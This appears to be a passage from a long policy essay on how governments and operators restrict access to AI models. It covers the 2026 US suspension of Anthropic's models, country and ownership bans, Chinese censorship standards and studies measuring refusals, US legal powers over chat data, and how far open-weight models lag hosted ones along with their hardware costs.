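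The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a suspension of less than three weeks. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's conditions were that Anthropic look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and computing capacity for their research. The government's closer involvement in Anthropic's releases has no end date.

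The US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and told the government which partners were taking part, but said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House then cleared the model and OpenAI scheduled the public release for 9 July.

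This was formally a request, and nobody lost access to a model they already had. But OpenAI received it about two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best model offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models.

Some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI. A European user could have moved to another American operator in June, because the order named only Anthropic's models. Moving would not have helped if Lutnick had sent the same letter to every American operator.

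### Countries, owners and passports

OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude whole countries on their own initiative. In June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. It had never offered ChatGPT there, but Chinese companies had been building products on its models through the API.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to cover ownership, because companies from excluded countries had been getting around them through foreign subsidiaries. Its announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), bars any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent can therefore lose access even if it has no office in China.

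Anthropic's main argument was that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or work with intelligence services. It added that the companies might use Claude's answers to train their own models and then compete with American and allied companies. The first reason is about security, while the second also protects Anthropic's business. An outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered, and Anthropic itself may not distinguish them sharply.

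Anthropic's restrictions on Russian companies predated November 2026, when several Russian outlets presented them as new. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had tightened its rules for companies under Russian control, effective 12 November. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the May and November lists of supported regions in Anthropic's archive and found them identical. The rules already barred employees of companies registered in Russia, even if they worked abroad. The November update to Anthropic's usage policy dealt with other matters, such as election interference, surveillance and weapons software.

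Enforcement seems to have become stricter that autumn. Users in Russia and Hong Kong reported losing access even through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, according to Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude*. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reports that about 90% of active Russian users may have faced restrictions, though that figure is tentative.

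Some people also lost their accounts while living in countries where Claude is available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand who used Claude for work. Anthropic asked him to prove his identity through Persona, an outside service that requires a photo of a document and a face scan. Anthropic closed his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport. It had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

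Anthropic did not comment, and its list of supported regions does not mention citizenship. One user received a letter saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed them, but it did not specify any violation. These are the users' own accounts, and some users may have left out another reason for the ban. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, although China is excluded too, so nationality alone can't explain every result. One banned user could still export his chats but could not send new questions, and his appeal failed.

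Only some users have to pass such a check. Suspicious activity or the use of a feature that requires more trust can trigger one, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. If checks become common, Anthropic could apply another order like the June one only to foreigners, and Americans would keep their access. That would reduce the disruption but also make it easier to exclude a particular group without anyone else noticing.

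Regional rules can also cut off people they were not meant for. Anthropic offers Claude in Ukraine except in Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions, which Russia wholly or partly occupies. The exclusion follows the regions' administrative borders, so it also covers the cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, which Ukraine holds. Izvestia Ukraine's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні* (2026) reports that people in Zaporizhzhia lost access to Claude on both mobile and home internet, and that people in Kherson could not buy or activate a subscription. Anthropic also bars companies registered in these regions, even if their staff work in Kyiv.

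Izvestia Ukraine blames a new version of the regional policy that took effect this year. Meduza found no change in the wording between May and November, so Anthropic either changed it before May or began enforcing wording it already had.

Soon after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI blocked all of Ukraine because sanctions applied to the occupied areas. A deputy minister, quoted in Sundries' *OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Ukraine*, said the company did not know how to tell customers in those areas from customers in the rest of the country. Like Anthropic in June, but on a much larger scale, OpenAI blocked everyone a rule might cover because it could not identify the people it did cover.

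People in excluded countries sometimes use relay services, such as the unofficial resellers that failed fingerprint checks. Relays are also vulnerable because their users depend on both the relay's owner and the operator, and either one's government can intervene. China acted against relay services in August 2026, so some of its residents now face barriers from both the operator and their own government.

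### Competitors and paying customers

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude models. Windsurf, which makes software that helps people write code, said it had less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

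Windsurf looked for capacity at other companies that hosted Claude. Its customers, who had done nothing to cause the dispute, could connect their own Anthropic accounts, usually at extra cost. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition bought Windsurf instead. Windsurf soon had full access to Claude again, which suggests that the prospective owner mattered more than the capacity shortage.

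On 1 August that year, Anthropic confirmed that it had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, and the company said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is normal in the industry, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

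That exception benefits the public because competitors are among the few organisations with the money and expertise to test an advisor thoroughly. But Anthropic grants it at its own discretion and decides what counts as an evaluation, even though it is the company being tested. Henry George was in a worse position than OpenAI when Western Union cut him off, because OpenAI had its own models.

Most people experience a milder form of this power through subscription limits. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for paying users in August 2025, after some had run its coding tool almost nonstop. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then had to buy credits. Running a large model is expensive, and without limits a few heavy users could slow the service for everyone else. Still, the operator sets the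 limit and can change it during a subscription.

Free users often can't get the best model at any level of use. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* gives people on the Free and Go plans GPT-5.6 Luna, while the more capable Sol requires a more expensive plan. Anthropic lists its newest model for paid plans in *Claude Fable 5.2*, and charges software developers $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of the same length therefore costs

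1,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.048

or about five cents. That is cheap for one question about a mole, but a person who asked twenty a day would pay almost $29 a month.

Operators also keep some models from the public, however much people would pay. The Information reported that in April 2026 Anthropic shared an early Mythos model only with selected partners because of its hacking abilities. The approved list Lutnick issued in June worked the same way, except that the government chose who was on it. Restricting access may well be sensible for a model that can break into computer systems, but it also gives the organisations on the list better help than everyone else during the months when the model is furthest ahead.

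### How quickly, and how often

These cases prove that operators and governments can withdraw access, and they give some idea of how fast.

| Who lost access | Who decided | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| All users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended the block to everyone | none |
| Users who showed a Russian passport, 2026 | Anthropic | none, by their account |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Anthropic | less than five days |
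| Developers in China using OpenAI's API, 2024 | OpenAI | about two weeks |

Four cases are too few to show that governments act faster than companies. Even two weeks is a short time for a business that has built a product on one model, though a person who only wants advice can usually find another advisor in minutes.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often access is blocked, limited or withdrawn, because journalists write about a developer in New Zealand who loses his account for no obvious reason, not about the spammers whom the same system correctly bans. Calculating a rate would require the number of closed accounts, the reasons for closing them, and the share of closures that were mistakes.

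If private pressure on an operator succeeds, the public may never learn of it. Bove cites a Politico report that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, resisted. If he had agreed, Anthropic might have announced a technical problem, and nobody outside would have known that a government was involved. The June case is so well documented partly because the two sides disagreed.

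A local model would have protected users against every cutoff in the table, as long as they already had a copy and the hardware to run it. Rival operators protect users less consistently. In June, GPT-5.5 and others kept running and were good substitutes for Fable 5. Rivals are less useful to someone in China, although the country has capable advisors of its own. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available there.

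### The value of a recall

The power to switch a model off can also protect people. If someone discovers that an advisor gives real help to people attacking power grids, its operator can stop serving it within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. Its complaint about the June order was that such decisions should follow a transparent process set out in law and rest on technical facts.

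Whether a recall is worth its cost depends on how much it takes away from attackers. Suppose *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm if it is, *m* the share of that harm which attackers could not do with other tools, and *C* the cost to everyone who loses the model. A recall is worthwhile if

*p* × *m* × *H* > *C*

If the harm would be 100 times the cost and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, *m* has to exceed 5% to justify a recall. Anthropic's tests imply that *m* was close to zero in June, because attackers could have used models that the order did not cover. The government may have believed that Fable 5 could do something those models couldn't, in which case a recall could have been right even on fairly weak evidence. The main disagreement was over whether Fable 5 had such a capability, and outsiders can't settle it without seeing the government's assessment.

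The shutdown also reduced protection against cyberattacks. Axios reported that it had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, and some of the experts who wrote to Lutnick defend large companies' systems. A temporary recall can still make sense if it allows time for a repair. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless requests from programmers.

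Unlike a safety recall, the June order distinguished between users. Its bar on foreign nationals fits the fear of foreign military intelligence, but it would have left the models available to American criminals if Anthropic had been able to sort its users. The letter of 26 June then gave Lutnick a list of who could use Mythos 5, which he could change at any time.

Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". An official who had to consult three other departments would certainly act more slowly. To avoid that delay, a law could let the government take a dangerous model offline immediately for everyone, but require it to justify the decision to a court within days. That would keep most of the benefit of a fast recall without letting one official decide who gets the better advisor.

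## How states direct operators: laws, orders and comparisons of answers

China regulates the answers of public AI advisors in more detail than any other large country. It publishes its rules, and outsiders have repeatedly tested the models that must follow them.

### What a Chinese service must pass

The Chinese central government's basic rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. They cover any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Operators must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, obscenity and false information. They are legally responsible for the content as its producers. If they find illegal content, they must stop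 generating it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. They must also report users who use the service to break the law.

Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed registration, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, now defines the tests quite exactly. It took effect on 1 November 2025.

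| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers avoid 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The last row prevents an operator from passing with a model that refuses every question about China. The questions in that row must cover the country's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so the model needs acceptable answers about them.

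The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it, so an operator can't pass with a filter alone and has to train much of the suppression into the weights. The operator also needs a filter, because the standard requires operators to screen users' questions and suspend people who keep entering forbidden material. The recommended keyword list has at least 10,000 entries and is updated weekly.

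These rules can still apply when a model runs on a phone or laptop. An operator that offers a service on users' own devices must make the service check answers against a keyword list and keep safety logs, which the device can upload when it connects or export locally. Someone who downloads only the model's weights and runs them with other software has neither the keyword check nor the logs.

The standard's translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so hard. However, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. According to the regulator, the company BaiChuan dropped questionable data sources during the campaign, and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic content.

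### The same questions, hosted and downloaded

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one of them released before the 2023 Measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved a cause.

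Suppression can also take the form of false answers, which are less visible than refusals. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A user who had never heard of Liu might believe this answer.

A user cannot tell from any of this whether downloading the model would help. Downloading the weights avoids a filter that runs on the service, but not suppression the model learned in training.

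Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) studied the filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they asked five hosted services 80 potentially sensitive questions, five times each, and read the traffic between the servers and their own browser. The table gives the share of questions that a filter blocked at least once.

| Service | In English | In Simplified Chinese |
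|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% |

Some filters withdrew answers that the model had already written. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping. The answer reached the researchers' computer, but the screen displayed a content warning instead. Blocks on questions were highly consistent, while blocks on answers were erratic, presumably in part because the model words its answer differently each time. Ablove and colleagues note that the open-weight versions of these models lack the filters.

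*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" when researchers used the API of its developer, Moonshot. When they sent identical requests to Moonshot's machines through another company's proxy, the model answered all of them. The questions were about companies, but a Chinese leader's name in the attached documents usually triggered the refusals in that study. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that the hosted version of GLM-5.3 rejected every request containing 1,024 encyclopedia extracts. The error message didn't identify the offending passage, so one paragraph could make a 126,000-token request useless.

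Suppression can also be built into a model's weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that DeepSeek's R1 still avoided sensitive subjects when people ran it privately. They collected about 10,030 questions that R1 suppressed and that three other models did not flag as unsafe. Because they kept only suppressed questions, this number is not a refusal rate. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before answering, but it skipped that step on these questions. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and openly refused in only 2.7%, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the suppression.

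The best test would put the same questions to the same weights both ways. Suppose the downloaded model suppresses a share *d* of the answers, and the hosted service's filter catches a share *f* of the rest. The hosted service then suppresses

*h* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*

In a made-up example where *d* is 40% and *f* is 25%, *h* is 55%, so downloading the model brings back 15 answers in every 100 and leaves 40 missing. The studies above can't provide real figures, because Ablove's team measured only the filters and Naseh's team chose questions that R1 was already known to suppress.

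How much remains in the weights also depends on the language. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, found that the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. Bias against China would not easily explain the difference between languages, although CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win.

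In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the logic behind the refusals by giving ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found that censors of Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The difference between settings also appeared in open-weight models, although Liu and colleagues can't separate the effects of filters from those of training.

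Open weights allow people to change what the developer trained into a model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that independent groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it avoided, which reduced its political refusals and left its reasoning intact. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT tested one pair of models and has a business interest in the result. Few ordinary users will retrain a model, but they can download one that somebody else has retrained.

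A state can also influence models without giving any operator an order. Fortune (2026) describes research which found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus and other American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. The models had apparently picked them up from training data. Heavy refusal also occurs outside China. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates when asked about political figures in Russian.

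### American orders, contracts and letters

The US government has no comparable list of forbidden answers, and the First Amendment would make one very hard to defend in court. Instead, it has set conditions on the models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also says the federal government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

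The White House budget office followed with guidance in December, telling agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for usage policies, descriptions of the model and similar documents, as well as a way for staff to report bad answers. Sellers don't have to hand over the model's weights. Under the order, they can show neutrality partly by disclosing their system prompts, which outside testers have long wanted them to do.

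A purchasing condition is much weaker than a command. A Chinese operator that fails the rules can lose the right to serve the public, while an American one loses a customer. The condition can still affect ordinary users, because keeping one model for everybody is cheaper than maintaining a separate federal version, so a developer might adjust the model it sells to all. The order's idea of neutrality is also lopsided, since its chief example of a dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion". Only a comparison of answers from before and after the order could show whether it has changed any public advisor.

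State officials have tried to influence operators by letter. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records. In December, dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to the leading operators about flattering and delusional answers that had harmed vulnerable people, and asked for safeguards such as outside audits.

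Neither letter had the force of a court order. In the December letter, officials asked for protection against a recognisable harm, whereas Bailey objected to a political opinion. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. Users would find that rule hard to enforce. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court ruled that the plaintiffs, who included Missouri and social media users whose posts had been removed, could not sue over federal pressure because they couldn't trace the removals to the officials. Tracing a changed AI answer to an official's letter would be even harder, because users can see that a post is missing but may not know that an answer has changed.

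The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026 began over a contract. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department's position had some merit, since few people would want a software supplier to decide military policy. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

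The department reached an agreement with OpenAI, and buying from another company would have been an ordinary purchasing decision on its own. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which keeps military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

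The dispute was over what the military could do with Claude, and nobody ordered Anthropic to change its answers to the public. But it shows how quickly a purchasing condition can turn into a penalty that goes well beyond the contract. A rival deciding whether to resist a later request about answers would have to consider that risk. However, Pfefferkorn reports in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic refused, so an operator can gain users by refusing, at least when the dispute is public.

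### Laws for obtaining conversations

Outsiders cannot tell by testing an advisor's answers whether a state is reading users' questions, so they depend on legal texts, leaks and whatever operators disclose.

In the United States, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It restricts when communications companies may give customers' messages to the government and sets out how the government can compel them to do so. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers conversations with an AI.

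Pfefferkorn argues that the Act covers chatbot prompts and replies. Courts have accepted for more than twenty years that the exchange between a browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end, and they have treated search queries as its content. Prompts and replies look much the same. The government seems to agree, because the agents who sought the ChatGPT account in Maine cited the Act in their application, though she admits that an agent may just have copied that paragraph from a template.

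The Act's weak point is its definitions. Part of its protection covers data that a company holds only to store or process for the customer, and that part may not apply if the company can also use the contents for other purposes. An operator that trains on chats or uses them to choose ads arguably does so. If the Act didn't apply, neither would its ban on voluntarily giving the government the contents of messages.

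The Constitution may still protect users. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to read stored email, and EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the same applies to chat logs. OpenAI asks for a warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn notes that Musk's xAI has a vaguer policy, under which it accepts "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". A prosecutor can usually issue a subpoena without showing a judge probable cause.

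Other powers reach further or tell the user less.

| Power | What it reaches | Who approves it | Whether the user learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant (US) | Chats and account records | A judge | Depends on the operator, and a court can forbid it |
| National security letter (US) | Subscriber and billing records, but no chats | A senior FBI official | Usually not, since the FBI can impose secrecy |
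| FISA section 702 (US) | Communications of foreigners abroad | A secret court approves general rules, not each target | Normally not, unless prosecutors use the material |
| National Intelligence Law (China) | Whatever help intelligence agencies need | The law requires no court order | No, helpers must keep intelligence work secret |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | A company's ability to carry out later warrants | A minister and a judicial commissioner | No, the company may not reveal the notice without permission |

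Section 702 is the most important of these for people outside the United States. Congress added it to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 as a temporary power and has renewed it several times. The government may use it to target only foreigners outside the country, and doesn't need an individual warrant for each one. Whether an AI operator is a communications company covered by section 702 and national security letters again depends on the legal definitions, though Congress widened the section 702 definition in 2024.

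Storing chats in another country gives limited protection. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are. The Act also lets approved foreign governments, so far including Britain and Australia, send orders directly to American companies. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and OpenAI (2026) tells foreign police to go through the Irish authorities in most cases. Whether an American court would accept that as the only route probably depends on how much control the parent company has over the Irish data.

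China's Interim Measures forbid operators from "illegally" giving users' records to others, which still allows disclosure that another law requires. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work in accordance with the law. An operator would therefore have little ground for refusing a request from an intelligence agency, although the law's text does not show how often agencies make such requests.

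A British technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to hand over messages, which can include the ability to remove encryption that the company applied. The notice doesn't itself require the company to hand any over. Reports in February 2025 revealed that Apple had received one for encrypted iCloud backups. Apple stopped offering that encryption to British users, who lost the protection without any court examining their individual conduct.

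### One firm instead of millions of people

Many of these demands serve aims that most people share. Police need evidence from chats to catch people who abuse children, and nearly everybody wants an advisor to refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Even China's list of forbidden content includes incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred. But the same list, filter and retraining also protect the nation's image, and an operator that has set them up for one purpose can use them for the other with little extra work.

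Acting through operators is also extraordinarily cheap. Ablove and colleagues cite figures of more than 600 million users of language models in China and 188 approved operators in 2024. That comes to

600,000,000 / 188 ≈ 3.2 million

users for each company that officials have to supervise. A censor who wanted to influence that many private conversations one at a time would need an army. Here an official can ask for a new keyword, and the operator can apply it to everybody within a week.

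On the other hand, a company can afford lawyers to fight orders that its users would never hear about. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, except where the law forbids it or in unusual cases such as emergencies. It says it weighs the legal basis and the effect on human rights when a government asks it to remove or restrict content. EFF wants operators to go further and commit to fighting bulk orders in court. Such promises are useful, but an operator can keep them only where the law lets it refuse an order or disclose it. Under the British and Chinese rules in the table, it may not tell users that it received an order.

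## Measured gap and hardware cost of open-weight and local models

If a government orders an operator to change its advisor's answers, the order doesn't change a copy that someone already runs at home. How many people could protect themselves this way depends on how good the downloadable models are and how much they cost to run.

### The lag in months and in points

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this gap with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

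The lag on the day an open model comes out is

lag = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the day its weights become public and *T* is the first day on which the public could use a closed model with at least the same score. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Ergo's was 177.

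The gap is therefore smallest on release day. If a new leading open model came out every 100 days, always 64 days behind at first, people using the latest one would be 64 + 100/2 = 114 days behind on average.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag of open-weight models over every day in a period. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). In October 2025, it put the lag at three months, or 7 points.

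Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a lag of four months seems too short. The lag is this short partly because Epoch treats an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Epoch probably counts the two as level. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

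A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability when the leading models have just improved sharply. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 60 on the same index, against GLM-5.2's 51.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap between open-weight and closed models on Epoch's index at 5 points on 1 September. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that two closed models had since scored above 166 by late October, changing the top of the index.

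### Why benchmarks may understate the lag

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks without improving it at anything else. Epoch thinks developers of open-weight models may do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse than closed ones on benchmarks whose questions are kept private. Epoch's index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

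Other researchers have measured the lag in narrower ways. Mozilla's own estimate uses the length of the tasks models can complete. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch's Barry in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a combined measure from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones.

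| Test | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Combined measure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
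| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows are the best evidence that public benchmarks overstate the performance of open models, because one study produced both with the same method. If those two figures are right, the true lag may be nearly twice the lag estimated from the general indexes.

The lag doesn't seem to be shrinking steadily either. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post from June 2026, found an average lag of just under five months across 18 measures, with an almost flat trend. Open models had caught up a lot in coding and slipped a little in most other areas. The post's title is partly a joke about one index, whose trend line reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day Raschka measured 93 days.

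Mozilla's figures give some idea of what a few months mean in practice. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months is a factor of

2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

When a closed model can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model has the same success rate on tasks of about seven hours. This gap matters to a programmer who leaves a model working overnight, but probably much less to the person with the changing mole. The tests mostly cover coding, science and reasoning, though, so they are poor evidence about everyday advice. People on free plans also don't get the best hosted model, so the gap they would notice is smaller.

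### Models that fit on one graphics card

The leading open-weight models are far too big for a home computer. A consumer graphics card usually has 32 GB of memory or less, which limits it to models of around 30 billion weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for such a card trail the best models by a year or less.

That finding is old for this field, but Epoch's scores allow a rough check. In February 2026, Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion weights scored 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, had scored 147.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also released in February, scored 156.6. Someone with one graphics card was therefore about 12 points behind the best hosted model, while someone who could run the largest open models was 8 points behind on average.

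A home copy may also score somewhat lower, because it usually has to be quantized to fit on the card and Alibaba's hosted version may not be quantized.

### Memory and speed

A model's weights need

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 500 GB of memory, and one with 30 billion needs 15 GB. Both need some additional memory for the conversation.

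Speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read its memory. For each token, the processor has to read all the weights that it uses. Developers usually divide very large models into parts called experts, of which only a few work on any one token. If 32 billion of the trillion weights are active, each token requires reading 16 GB. With a memory bandwidth of 800 GB per second, the machine can write at most

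800 / 16 = 50 tokens per second

which is faster than most people read. A 30-billion-weight model that uses all its weights for every token reads 15 GB each time, so its limit is 53. The smaller model is hardly any faster, but it needs only about a thirtieth of the memory.

Both limits are optimistic. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 100 seconds for an answer that follows 5,000 tokens of reasoning.

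Small models can use a mixture-of-experts design too. *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an estimate that the 35-billion-weight Qwen model, with about 3 billion weights active, would run at about 17 tokens per second on a basic Mac mini with 16 GB of memory. The weights take up 17.5 GB at 4 bits each, so the computer has to fetch some of them from its much slower disk. Even so, 17 tokens per second is a comfortable reading speed, and many people already own a computer like this.

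At the other end, Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active. It needs 550 GB at 4 bits and could write at most 29 tokens per second at the same bandwidth. Kimi K3, which came out in July, has 2.8 trillion weights according to Tunguz (2026), so it needs 1,400 GB, also at 4 bits.

### The price of a private machine

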